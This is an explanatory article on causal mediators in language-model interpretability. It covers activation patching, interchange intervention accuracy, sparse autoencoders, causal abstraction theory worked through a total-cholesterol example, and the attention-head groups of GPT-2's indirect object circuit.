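# Coarse-grained causal mediators in language model interpretability

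## What a causal mediator is and what makes one coarse

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word. Its builders choose how to train it, but nobody writes the rules it uses to turn a prompt into a prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those rules from the network's internals. Those in the field's causal branch change something inside the model while it runs and observe the output. What they change is a *causal mediator*, a quantity through which an input affects the output.

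A mediator can be as small as a single number among millions or as large as everything that passes through a layer. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) organize their survey of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, by this choice of unit. They think better mediators than the usual ones almost certainly exist, and that some may be larger than the units most researchers now study.

### The parts of a transformer

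Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of *d* numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which typically contains two submodules, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block moves information between tokens. It has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes how much weight one token should give to the others and passes along a weighted mix of their contents. The MLP applies a learned non-linear function to each token's vector separately.

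Both submodules add their output to the token's vector, and researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model turns the sum into a score, or *logit*, for each word in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers have run many of these experiments on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, 144 heads in all. Mueller and colleagues use *neuron* to mean one coordinate of any of these vectors. A neuron's *activation* is its value on a given input.

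### Mediators and indirect effects

Mediation analysis comes from the study of cause and effect in fields like medicine. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies it to language models and borrows an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. A doctor cannot treat the same patient twice to separate the two effects, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same sentence with any internal value changed.

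Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. In their example the model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" at a probability of 22.4% and with "he" at 3.1%. For "The man said that" the figures are 2.4% and 31.5%. Something inside the model carries the difference between "nurse" and "man" to the prediction. The *indirect effect* measures how much of it passes through one mediator *z*. In the notation of an earlier version of the survey, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), it is

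$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

Here *x* is the input and *m* is some number computed from the output. The value *z*₁ is what the mediator takes on *x* when nobody interferes, and *z*₂ is the value that the researcher puts in its place. The "do" marks a value set from outside. (Conventions vary: Vig and colleagues use a proportional change instead of a plain difference, and other definitions subtract in the opposite order.)

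Researchers usually get *z*₂ by *activation patching*, which means replacing an internal activation with the one the model computes on another input. For the two prompts above, with one attention head as the mediator, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model on "The man said that" and save the head's output.
2. Run it on "The nurse said that", but overwrite the head's output with the saved one.
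3. Compare the prediction with that of an ordinary run on "The nurse said that".

Let *m* be the probability of "she" minus the probability of "he". The ordinary run gives 0.224 − 0.031 = 0.193. Suppose the patched run gives 0.15 for "she" and 0.12 for "he" (these two numbers are invented; the other probabilities come from Vig and colleagues). Then *m* falls to 0.03, and the indirect effect is 0.193 − 0.03 = 0.163. Changing the word itself would lower *m* to 0.024 − 0.315 = −0.291, a total effect of 0.484. The indirect effect through this head would therefore be about a third of the total effect.

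In the real experiments, the effect was concentrated in a few components. On a set of sentences about pronouns, Vig and colleagues found that intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as large an effect as intervening on all of them.

A patching result depends on the second prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Patching from the same sentence in Italian finds the parts that track the language, and may entirely miss the parts that recall facts because both runs use them in the same way. The choice of *m* also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer a difference of logits to a difference of probabilities, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty,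 depending on the starting probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that such choices can change researchers' conclusions. It also reports tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting the input push the model into states it would not reach on ordinary text, which would make the resulting claims unreliable.

A mediator may need to include several components, because testing them one at a time can miss their joint effect. Suppose component C fires if A *or* B is active. Knocking out either one alone changes nothing, because the other still activates C. A researcher who patches one component at a time would therefore dismiss both, although C needs at least one of them. If C instead needs A *and* B, the problem arises when the researcher restores good activations to a broken run, because restoring either one alone has no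 effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that both arrangements can occur in real transformers, for instance when a backup head takes over from a head that the researcher has disabled.

### Interchange interventions

An indirect effect measures how much a component matters but doesn't show what the component represents. To test a claim about representation, a researcher writes down the algorithm they think the network follows, makes the same change in the algorithm and the network, and compares the results.

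Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. The hypothesis is that the model adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and keeps a variable for whether to carry the one. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applies the method to the language model Alpaca, calls the two inputs the *base* and the *source*. Suppose the base is 13 + 8 and the source is 11 + 2. In the algorithm, the carry is 1 for the base and 0 for the source, so changing only the base's carry to 0 changes the answer from 21 to 11. To test the network, researchers save the activations that supposedly hold the carry while it runs on 11 + 2, and write them into its run on 13 + 8. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also answer 11, which is not the answer to either sum.

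This is an *interchange intervention*. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of such interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{interventions with matching outputs}}{\text{all interventions tried}}$$

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as an average over all combinations of base and source inputs. The measure is graded because a network trained on a complex task is unlikely to fit a neat algorithm perfectly. At 100%, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, which means it is a simple causal model that predicts the effects of matching interventions on the network.

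IIA is a stricter test than task accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that takes two true-or-false inputs and answers correctly on all four combinations. The proposed algorithm has two internal variables, and each can be tested with 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs, for 32 interventions in total. The network's output differs from the algorithm's on six of them, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%, and the network does not work the way the algorithm does.

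### From neurons to directions

Early causal studies mostly intervened on neurons or full layers. Neurons are an obvious choice because they are already part of the network and can be examined one by one. But many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Overwriting it changes all three at once, and a researcher cannot tell from its activation which of them is present.

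The leading explanation is *superposition*. A vector of *d* numbers has only *d* neurons, but it can hold far more than *d* concepts if each concept corresponds to its own *direction*, a weighted sum of neuron activations:

$$\text{direction} = \alpha \cdot h_i + \beta \cdot h_j + \dots + b$$

Two neurons can represent three concepts as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, where the neurons' activations are the horizontal and vertical coordinates. If only one concept is active at a time, the vector is enough to identify it, even though neither neuron corresponds to a single concept. This arrangement, called superposition, works for language models because any given text involves only a few of the concepts that the model can represent.

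This moved the search from neurons to directions, and created a new problem, since there are infinitely many directions to try. A *sparse autoencoder* narrows them down. It is a small extra network that researchers train on a model's activations *h*:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

The first step turns *h* into a much longer list of numbers *f* (ReLU sets negative values to zero), and the second step rebuilds *h* from that list. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalises using many entries of *f* at once. As a result, each entry, or feature, tends to stand for one recognisable thing and has its own direction in the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 researchers could extract such features from models with billions of parameters.

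Sparse autoencoders need no prior hypothesis, which is useful because people's guesses can be wrong. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to play the board game Othello. One team looked for a representation of black and white pieces, but later work found that the model represents pieces as "mine" and "the opponent's", which switch with every turn. However, the patterns an autoencoder finds in activations may not affect the output, so researchers need to intervene on them to test whether they do. The autoencoder also reconstructs the activations imperfectly, and nobody knows the true list of features to check its results against. The evidence on their usefulness is mixed. In one comparison in the survey, removing autoencoder directions reduced bias much better than removing neurons did, while in another, supervised methods of finding directions clearly outperformed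 sparse autoencoders.

### Two senses of "coarse"

A direction is a small unit. When people propose something coarser, they may mean either of two things.

One is extent: how much of the network a single mediator covers. A neuron is at the fine end of this scale and a stretch of several layers is at the coarse end. *Granularity* here always refers to extent. (Heimersheim and Nanda use the word the other way round and speak of "higher granularity" for smaller units.)

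A mediator is coarse in the other sense, abstraction, if it stands for a higher-level variable that has the same value across many detailed states of the network. For example, the carry when adding two numbers is 1 for 13 + 8, 17 + 5 and 46 + 29, although the activations differ in all three cases.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares neural networks to the weather or an economy, where the many *microvariables* become manageable only when grouped into *macrovariables*. It divides the process of simplifying a detailed model into three operations. Marginalisation drops variables, variable merge combines several variables into one, and value merge treats several values of a variable as the same value. Variable merge produces a mediator with large extent, while a higher-level variable like the carry also requires value merge.

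Extent and abstraction can vary independently. The full state of a layer has a large extent but no abstraction, because two states that differ only in the tenth decimal place of one neuron still count as different values. A single direction in one layer might hold the carry, which would make it tiny in extent but fairly abstract. Arguments and evidence for studying large regions therefore do not automatically support studying high-level variables, or vice versa.

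### What a good mediator should do

Mueller and colleagues distinguish three reasons for looking inside a model: to explain a behaviour, to test a hypothesis about its mechanism, and to find where something happens in order to edit it. For each purpose, they want a mediator that balances four properties as well as possible.

- **Faithfulness**: the explanation stays true to the original model.
- **Generality**: it covers the widest possible range of data.
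- **Selectivity**: it accounts for the behaviour in question and for as little else as possible.
- **Sparsity**: it uses as little of the network as possible.

If the aim is to explain, they add the criterion of human-interpretability, which means a person has to be able to understand the result. If the aim is to test a hypothesis, interpretability matters less because the researcher already has an interpretation. The main criterion is then whether interventions change the output as predicted. They call this counterfactual faithfulness, and researchers typically measure it by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

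These criteria are much easier to state than to measure. Studies often report faithfulness and increasingly report sparsity. Few test generality, because that requires carefully chosen examples unlike the original data. Researchers mostly assume that selectivity will follow from faithfulness and sparsity. It is unclear whether anyone can measure interpretability reliably. Any comparison between mediator types therefore still depends a good deal on judgement.

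The survey's own comparison looks roughly like this, for a model with *L* layers and vectors of length *d*:

| Mediator | Number of candidates | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full layer or submodule | about *L* | Quick to search, broad in scope | Mixes many concepts |
| Attention head | *L* × heads per layer | Tracks relations between tokens | Polysemantic; other heads may compensate |
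| Neuron | about *L* × *d* | Native to the network, very small | Polysemantic |
| Set of neurons | about 2 to the power *L* × *d* | More expressive than one neuron | Too many sets to try |
| Direction | Infinite | Selective and often readable | Needs an extra trained module, which may be unfaithful |
| Subspace spanned by several directions | Infinite | Captures a variable spread over many neurons | Usually needs a hypothesis and matched pairs of inputs |

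They draw a general trade-off from this. Finer mediators tend to be sparse and selective, but they are harder to search for, and a direction found by optimisation may reflect the procedure more than the model. Coarser mediators tend to be general and easy to search for, but less sparse and selective. They are easy to search for when the architecture supplies them, as it does layers, but not when a researcher has to assemble them. A set of neurons, for example, covers more of the network than one neuron does but is far harder to find.

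### The full layer as a limiting case

An experiment is uninformative if its mediator is too coarse. Every later layer of a transformer works only from the residual stream it receives, so the state of the stream after a given layer, across all tokens, determines everything that follows. Mueller and colleagues therefore call the full layer a *causal bottleneck*. Replacing its whole state with the state from another input always makes the model produce exactly the other input's output.

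In the nurse example, *m* would go to −0.291 and the indirect effect would be 0.484, equal to the total effect. Every layer would give the same result. A researcher could predict this without running the experiment because it follows from the transformer's architecture, so it doesn't show how any layer represents gender.

IIA can expose an overly coarse mediator, but only under some hypotheses. Suppose someone claims that a full layer holds the carry. Copying the layer's state from 11 + 2 into 13 + 8 makes the model output 13, the answer to the source sum. The algorithm predicts 11, so the claim is correctly rejected. If the claimed variable is instead "the final answer", the swap matches the algorithm every time (provided that the model can add), even at the bottom of the network, where no addition has taken place. A perfect score is weak evidence when the mediator is so large that the score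 was guaranteed.

Researchers avoid this by patching less than the full state. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream at one layer and one token position, then moving to smaller components. Information at the other positions can then bypass the patch, so the result can differ from layer to layer. Mueller and colleagues accept full layers and submodules for narrowing a search and sometimes for editing a model, but consider them generally too coarse to explain a behaviour or verify a mechanism.

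### The proposal for larger mediators

Many possible mediators are coarser than a direction but finer than a full layer, and they are mostly unexplored. Mueller and colleagues suggest looking among them for multi-layer regions, or sets of components, that together accomplish a single behaviour. Such a region can span several layers without being a bottleneck, because the rest of the network keeps its own values when someone intervenes on the region, and the intervention can fail. The region also contains non-linear steps, so it can represent more complex functions than a weighted sum of activations in one layer can.

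The survey predicts that coarser mediators will improve generality, but not necessarily sparsity or human-interpretability. It therefore suggests that they will be better suited to testing hypotheses and localising or editing behaviour than to open-ended explanation, but it offers no experiments to support this view.

Grouping components helps in the case of A *or* B, where components back each other up and only the group shows its true effect. It is less clear how often this matters in practice. When Vig and colleagues intervened on all of a model's attention heads at once, the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by only 0.7% to 11.3%, so treating the heads as one unit would have added little for that behaviour. The more immediate obstacle is the number of groups to search, which is about 2 to the power *N* for *N* components. Shortcuts such as adding the most helpful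 component at each step do not guarantee the best group, and Mueller and colleagues know of no automatic method that can search over subgraphs of a network at scale.

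## What it means to set a macro-variable, shown on total cholesterol

To set a macro-variable such as the carry to 0, a researcher has to choose one of the many activation patterns that count as 0. If different patterns lead to different answers, "the effect of setting the carry to 0" has no definite value. The same problem came up earlier in medicine, with total cholesterol.

### Two kinds of cholesterol

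Medical researchers once thought that the total level of cholesterol in the blood was an important factor in heart disease. They tested this by putting patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) recall in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease in some experiments and increased it in others. In the simplified version used here, total cholesterol is the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it. A diet can raise the total by raising either one.

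Suppose a patient's risk score is

$$R = 40 + 0.2 \cdot \mathrm{LDL} - 0.3 \cdot \mathrm{HDL}$$

The coefficients are invented. A patient with an LDL of 110 and an HDL of 50 has a total of 160 and a risk score of 47. Here are four ways to raise that patient's total by 20:

| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | New total | New risk score | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 0 | 180 | 51 | +4 |
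| 0 | +20 | 180 | 41 | −6 |
| +12 | +8 | 180 | 47 | 0 |
| +30 | −10 | 180 | 56 | +9 |

If HDL changes by *h*, LDL has to change by 20 − *h*, and the risk changes by 4 − 0.5*h*. The instruction "raise total cholesterol by 20" doesn't specify *h*, so it doesn't determine the effect on risk. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call such an intervention *ambiguous* because the value of the macro-variable doesn't determine the values of the variables that make it up, and those variables cause the disease.

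In their example, LDL and HDL can each be high or low, and total cholesterol is Medium when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is then 0.1 if HDL is high and 0.8 if LDL is high. Their other figures imply that 48% of the population has heart disease, so setting the total to Medium can put a person's risk far below or far above average. The figures also imply that an observational study would find heart disease in 61% of people with a Medium total. That rate averages over people with high HDL and people with high LDL, so neither way of setting the total to Medium would produce it.

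Spirtes and Scheines consider what a researcher should report as the effect of setting the total to Medium. The researcher could honestly report the full range of effects, an average weighted by how likely each way of setting the total is, or "can't tell". A single number with no warning would be misleading, but a randomised trial produces one. If the trial's drug works through HDL, researchers will measure an effect of 0.1, and they can't tell from the data that another drug with the same effect on the total would have given 0.8. Activation patching from a single source prompt carries the same risk, since it shows the effect of one way of setting the mediator.

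### When the ambiguity disappears

If LDL and HDL both had a coefficient of 0.2, every row of the table would show a change of +4. With coefficients *a* and *b* the change is 20*a* + (*b* − *a*)*h*, which is independent of *h* only when *a* = *b*. In general, let *x* be the detailed state, τ(*x*) the value of the macro-variable in that state, and *f*(*x*) the effect. Setting the macro-variable has a definite effect if there is some function *g* such that

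$$f(x) = g(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every } x$$

In words, every lower-level way of producing the same value has to have the same effect.

Spirtes and Scheines give a second version of their example in which this holds. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 when the total is Low, 0.3 when it is Medium (whichever kind is high) and 0.8 when it is High. But high HDL also causes another illness in the example, raising its probability from 0.2 to 0.9, so setting the total to Medium still has no definite effect on that illness. Whether a macro-variable is well defined therefore depends on which effects the model includes.

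The second version also requires two probabilities to be exactly equal. Many methods of causal inference assume that such coincidences don't happen, and Spirtes and Scheines had to relax that assumption to allow for this one.

### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues turned the requirement into a relation between two causal models, which they call an *exact transformation*. It uses two translations. The function τ turns each low-level state into a high-level state, and the function ω turns each permitted low-level intervention into a high-level one. Geiger and colleagues write the version without probabilities as

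$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

where *L* is the low-level model, *H* the high-level model, *i* the intervention, and "Solve" the state that a model settles into. There are two routes to the same place. One is to intervene on the detailed model, let the consequences play out, and translate the result. The other is to translate the intervention first and apply it to the simple model. The results have to agree for every permitted intervention.

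For the patient in the table, setting LDL to 130 and HDL to 50 gives a total of 180 and a risk of 51. Setting them to 110 and 70 gives the same total but a risk of 41. A high-level model that contains only total cholesterol and risk gives only one risk for "set the total to 180", so it must be wrong for at least one of these settings. Rubenstein and colleagues therefore treat the cholesterol studies as the result of an invalid transformation.

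A modeller who may choose ω freely has a loophole. Suppose nobody intervenes on risk directly in the detailed model. The modeller could then translate the first intervention as "set the total to 180 and the risk to 51" and the second as "set the total to 180 and the risk to 41". Both sides of the equation would match, but only because the translation itself sets the risk to the right outcome.

### τ-abstraction and constructive abstraction

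*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) closes this loophole by letting τ determine ω. It translates a low-level intervention by collecting all low-level states compatible with it and applying τ to each. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states compatible with some high-level intervention, that intervention is the translation. Setting LDL to 110 and HDL to 70 leaves the risk open, so it can only translate to "set the total to 180". Setting LDL alone has no translation, because it doesn't fix the total. Likewise, if a region of six attention heads in a network holds the macro-variable, patching three of them corresponds to no intervention on the algorithm.

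A high-level model that passes under this rule is a *τ-abstraction* of the low-level one. Beckers and Halpern's relation also uses no probability distribution over background conditions. They had criticised exact transformations for relying on one, because a convenient choice of probabilities can hide a mismatch between two models. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) argues that this criticism doesn't apply to its framework, which requires interventions to match independently of the probabilities.

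Whether total cholesterol works as a macro-variable depends on which interventions are permitted. A *strong* τ-abstraction requires every high-level intervention to be available, and total cholesterol fails that test. But Beckers and Halpern show that ruling out certain low-level interventions can still leave a useful abstraction. If everyone in a study has an HDL of 50 and no permitted intervention changes it, a total of 180 always means an LDL of 130. It is then correct to say that raising the total by 20 adds 4 to the risk, but only as long as nobody changes HDL.

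*Constructive abstraction* also restricts how τ is built. In the version in *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), the modeller sorts the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, plus one for the variables that the high-level model leaves out. A separate function computes each high-level variable from its group. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which applies the definition to neural networks, notes that these functions together fully determine τ.

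Total cholesterol satisfies the grouping requirement. LDL and HDL form one group, the function adds them, and risk has its own group. Total cholesterol fails because LDL and HDL levels with the same total can have different effects on risk. Of the three operations in the previous section, the value merge causes this failure. Merging LDL and HDL into one variable whose value is the pair (130, 50) loses no information, but the value merge then turns (130, 50) and (110, 70) into the same value, 180.

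Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from a few technical exceptions, every strong τ-abstraction is also constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not. The grouping requirement is also awkward for neural networks, because two directions can use the same neurons and so can't be sorted into separate groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, and then group the coordinates. (Researchers often learn this map by gradient descent.)

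### Building the variable from its effects

Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona start from the other end. Their method, *causal feature learning*, doesn't test a macro-variable that somebody has proposed. It puts detailed states into the same group when they have the same effects. In the notation of Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, two states *x*₁ and *x*₂ belong together if

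$$P(Y \mid do(x_1)) = P(Y \mid do(x_2))$$

where *Y* is the outcome. To set the resulting macro-variable, a researcher sets the system to any state in the group. The choice can't matter for *Y*, because that is how the groups were formed.

With the invented coefficients, the method would group patients by 0.2 · LDL − 0.3 · HDL. A patient with an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50 scores 11, and so does a patient with an LDL of 145 and an HDL of 60, although their totals are 180 and 205. A patient with an LDL of 110 and an HDL of 70 also has a total of 180, but scores 1 and falls into a different group. In Spirtes and Scheines's first example, the four combinations of LDL and HDL have different probabilities of heart disease (0.4, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3), so the method puts each in its own group and simplifies nothing. In their second example, it produces three groups, which are exactly Low, Medium and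 High total cholesterol.

A theorem makes it unnecessary to test every state by experiment. States with the same observed relation to the outcome almost always have the same causal effect, even when a hidden common cause distorts the observed relation. The exceptions form a set of measure zero among the possible probability distributions. A researcher can therefore cluster observational data and then run one experiment per cluster. Huang and colleagues extend the theorem to continuous variables by dividing them into bins. They also prove that approximate groupings exist, in which states have similar effects on average. These help when exact grouping would put every state in its own group.

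Someone still has to choose *Y*. If *Y* is the illness that HDL causes, the method groups patients by HDL and ignores LDL. If *Y* is a language model's final answer and the states are those of a full layer, the groups are the possible answers, and this grouping is as uninformative as patching the full layer.

### Using only values that real inputs produce

A network's activations can take far more values than any text will produce, and nobody knows what most of them would mean in terms of the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues avoid this question by restricting the values a researcher may set them to. A pattern of activations in a group of neurons represents a carry of 0 if the network produces it on an input for which the algorithm computes a carry of 0. A pattern that no input produces has no meaning in the algorithm. Interchange interventions are therefore the only interventions permitted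 inside the network.

The medical equivalent would be to forbid "set this patient's total to 180" and allow only "give this patient the LDL and HDL levels of another patient". Every intervention then specifies definite lower-level values. The restriction also rules out some hypotheses before any patching. If two inputs produce identical activations in the group but the algorithm assigns them different carries, the group can't hold the carry.

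It doesn't guarantee that all permitted ways of setting the carry are equivalent, just as two real patients with a total cholesterol of 180 can have different amounts of each kind. But it lets researchers test for equivalence. The sums 11 + 2 and 24 + 5 both have a carry of 0, so patching the carry activations from either sum into 13 + 8 should make the network answer 11. If one gives 11 and the other gives 14, the activations hold more than the carry, and this ambiguity lowers the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

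An abstraction's measured accuracy depends on the choice of sources. Suppose a model of total cholesterol predicts that raising it by 20 always adds 4 to the risk, and that nine of the ten diets tested raise it through LDL and one through HDL. The model is right for the nine LDL diets and off by 10 for the HDL diet, so its average error is 1. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) grades abstractions by the largest error over all permitted interventions, which here would be 10. Geiger and colleagues let the researcher choose both a distribution over interventions and a statistic to summarise the errors. IIA is the special case where that statistic is the proportion of exact matches. An IIA of 90% can therefore mean small failures scattered across all kinds of source or a systematic failure on one rare kind.

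Even under this restriction, an interchange intervention can put the network in a state that no single input would produce, because it combines activations from two inputs that are each realistic only by themselves. The restriction also doesn't cover some other interventions researchers use, such as adding a multiple of some direction to the activations. If the result matches no recorded pattern, the hypothesis about the carry doesn't predict what the network should do.

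### Who chooses the variables

All of these definitions test whether a given set of variables fits together, but none of them supplies the variables. A critic can argue that the variables are therefore chosen before causal inference begins, partly by human judgement, and that the mathematics can't validate the choice. Somebody decided that total cholesterol, or the carry, was worth asking about. Different choices would have led to different hypotheses, which an experiment can't test unless someone thinks of them.

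Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, shows how deep the problem goes. Take two particles at positions 2 and 3 on a line. Someone could describe them by their positions, or by the mixtures

$$C = 2p_1 + p_2, \qquad D = p_1 + 2p_2$$

Each description contains all the information in the other. Moving only the first particle, from 2 to 0, changes one variable in the particle description but two in the other, where *C* falls from 7 to 3 and *D* from 8 to 6. Conversely, changing *C* alone requires moving both particles. Neurons and directions are related in the same way, so whether an intervention changes only one thing depends on the chosen description.

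Dropping variables from the model makes the problem worse. Suppose *C* now records whether two switches are in different positions. If both are off, flipping either one sets *C* to "different". A model that contains only *C* doesn't specify which switch to flip, and Spirtes notes that a randomised experiment wouldn't reveal this ambiguity. He raises the same worry about brain imaging, where researchers cluster thousands of tiny regions into larger ones and may be combining regions that have different functions. Treating a set of attention heads as one mediator carries the same risk.

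A defender of causal abstraction can reply that people use judgement to propose variables, but those variables must still pass a test. Total cholesterol seemed a sensible variable, and it failed. Networks suit such tests unusually well because, as Geiger and colleagues stress, researchers can measure and change every low-level variable with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

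The defender can also say that some descriptions are measurably worse than others. In Spirtes's example, the two positions are statistically independent, but the mixtures are correlated even though neither causes the other and they have no hidden common cause. Badly chosen variables can turn a simple causal chain into a graph with loops and correlated errors, and when Spirtes wrote, no known method could reliably recover graphs with both. But these differences won't always identify one best description. For the common linear models with normally distributed variables, he notes that infinitely many sets of variables satisfy the basic independence assumption.

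Another reply appeals to the purpose of an explanation. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that the crimson caused the peck is misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. "Red" is the better variable because it keeps the differences that affect whether the bird pecks and omits the rest. Someone still has to decide to ask about pecking, but after that, the bird's behavior determines the right level of detail.

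These replies work well against the charge that the choice of variables is arbitrary, but less well against the claim that judgement is always needed. Passing an interchange test shows that some activations behave like a variable in the proposed algorithm. The algorithm defines the carry, but a person still has to decide whether a name like "truthfulness" fits. The tests also become trivial to pass unless the alignment map's complexity is limited, and someone has to judge where to set that limit.

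Social scientists are debating a similar question about race and gender. Some argue that these can't be ordinary causal variables because they partly consist of a person's other features and so can't be changed separately from them. Others propose treating them as macro-variables. Huang and colleagues consider it an open empirical question whether such macro-variables can preserve the causal profile of those features.

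### Alternatives to a single macro-variable

Researchers can also define causal effects without a macro-variable. Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, define them on events instead of variables. An event is a set of possible outcomes, such as "this text is about politics", and it needs no separate high-level model or translation function. An outcome has an effect on an event if forcing that outcome changes the event's probability. In their main example, a traveller has a 0.625% chance of having to pay 1,000 Swiss francs for an accident. Forcing the traveller to buy insurance lowers that chance to 0, and forcing them to go without raises it to 1.5%, so both outcomes have an effect.

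In Spirtes and Scheines's first example, "total cholesterol is Medium" would be an event containing two outcomes. Forcing one lowers the probability of heart disease from 48% to 10%, and forcing the other raises it to 80%. Park and Zhou's definitions include both effects and don't require a single number for the event, so the ambiguity remains but is visible. But a list of effects isn't an algorithm, so for a hypothesis like the one about the carry, a researcher would still need a high-level model to compare with the network.

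*Operationalizing Complex Causes* (2021) addresses cases where nobody can set the supposed cause directly. It treats the available actions, such as giving particular drugs, as the interventions, and the complex cause as a mediator between action and outcome. The method first learns how each action shifts a list of candidate features, and then how those features predict the outcome. It can then forecast a new drug's effect on patients from its effect on the features, before the patients' outcomes are known. The forecast depends on the quality of the list and assumes that the drug affects the outcome only through the listed features. The method would work for cholesterol if LDL and HDL were separate features, but using only the total would repeat the mistake of treating them as interchangeable.

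Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, keep the high-level model but reorganise the theory around it. They observe that the field has no agreement on which notion of abstraction suits which situation, and they use category theory, the mathematics of how processes compose, to unify the existing notions under a single equation. They mainly distinguish abstractions by the direction of translation. An *upward* abstraction maps each specific low-level intervention, such as "set LDL to 130 and HDL to 50", to a high-level counterpart. Several low-level interventions can share a counterpart, which creates the ambiguity. A *downward* abstraction maps a type of high-level intervention, "set the total to some value", to one type of low-level intervention, "set LDL and HDL to some values". The two models then have to agree whichever low-level values the researcher fills in.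 For cholesterol they don't, so the abstraction fails as before.

Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter, *mechanism-level* version of constructive abstraction. The usual version compares the two models' overall behaviour after an intervention, while theirs requires each mechanism in the high-level model to match its own part of the low-level one. For addition, the network would need separate counterparts for the step that computes the carry and the step that uses it, and matching final answers would not be enough. They characterise mathematically when a constructive abstraction meets this standard, but leave open how often typical examples do.

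## Groups of attention heads in GPT-2's indirect object circuit

One way to build a mediator larger than a direction is to change several of the model's existing components together. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) did this with attention heads in GPT-2 small. Researchers still use this case as a benchmark, and it shows that a group of heads can have a large effect even when each head appears to have almost none when tested alone.

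### The task and the circuit

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model is given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

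A simple algorithm solves the task by finding all the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. To find out how the model does it, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They found a *circuit*, a part of the network responsible for one behaviour, which contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

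| Class | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about a name to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal from the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
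| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over after a researcher disables the name movers |

Each class can serve as one coarse mediator. Its value is the joint output of all its heads, and a researcher sets it by patching all of them at once. Wang and colleagues did this with the four S-inhibition heads to find out what information they pass on. It could be the repeated name ("John") or the position where that name first occurred. Swapping "Mary" and "John" in the first clause changes the position but not the repeated name, while replacing every name with a random one changes the name but not the position. They patched the group's output from such sentences into the original ones and got these logit differences:

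| | Same repeated name | Unrelated name | The other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same position | 3.55 | 2.45 | 1.77 |
| Other position | −0.99 | −1.96 | −3.16 |

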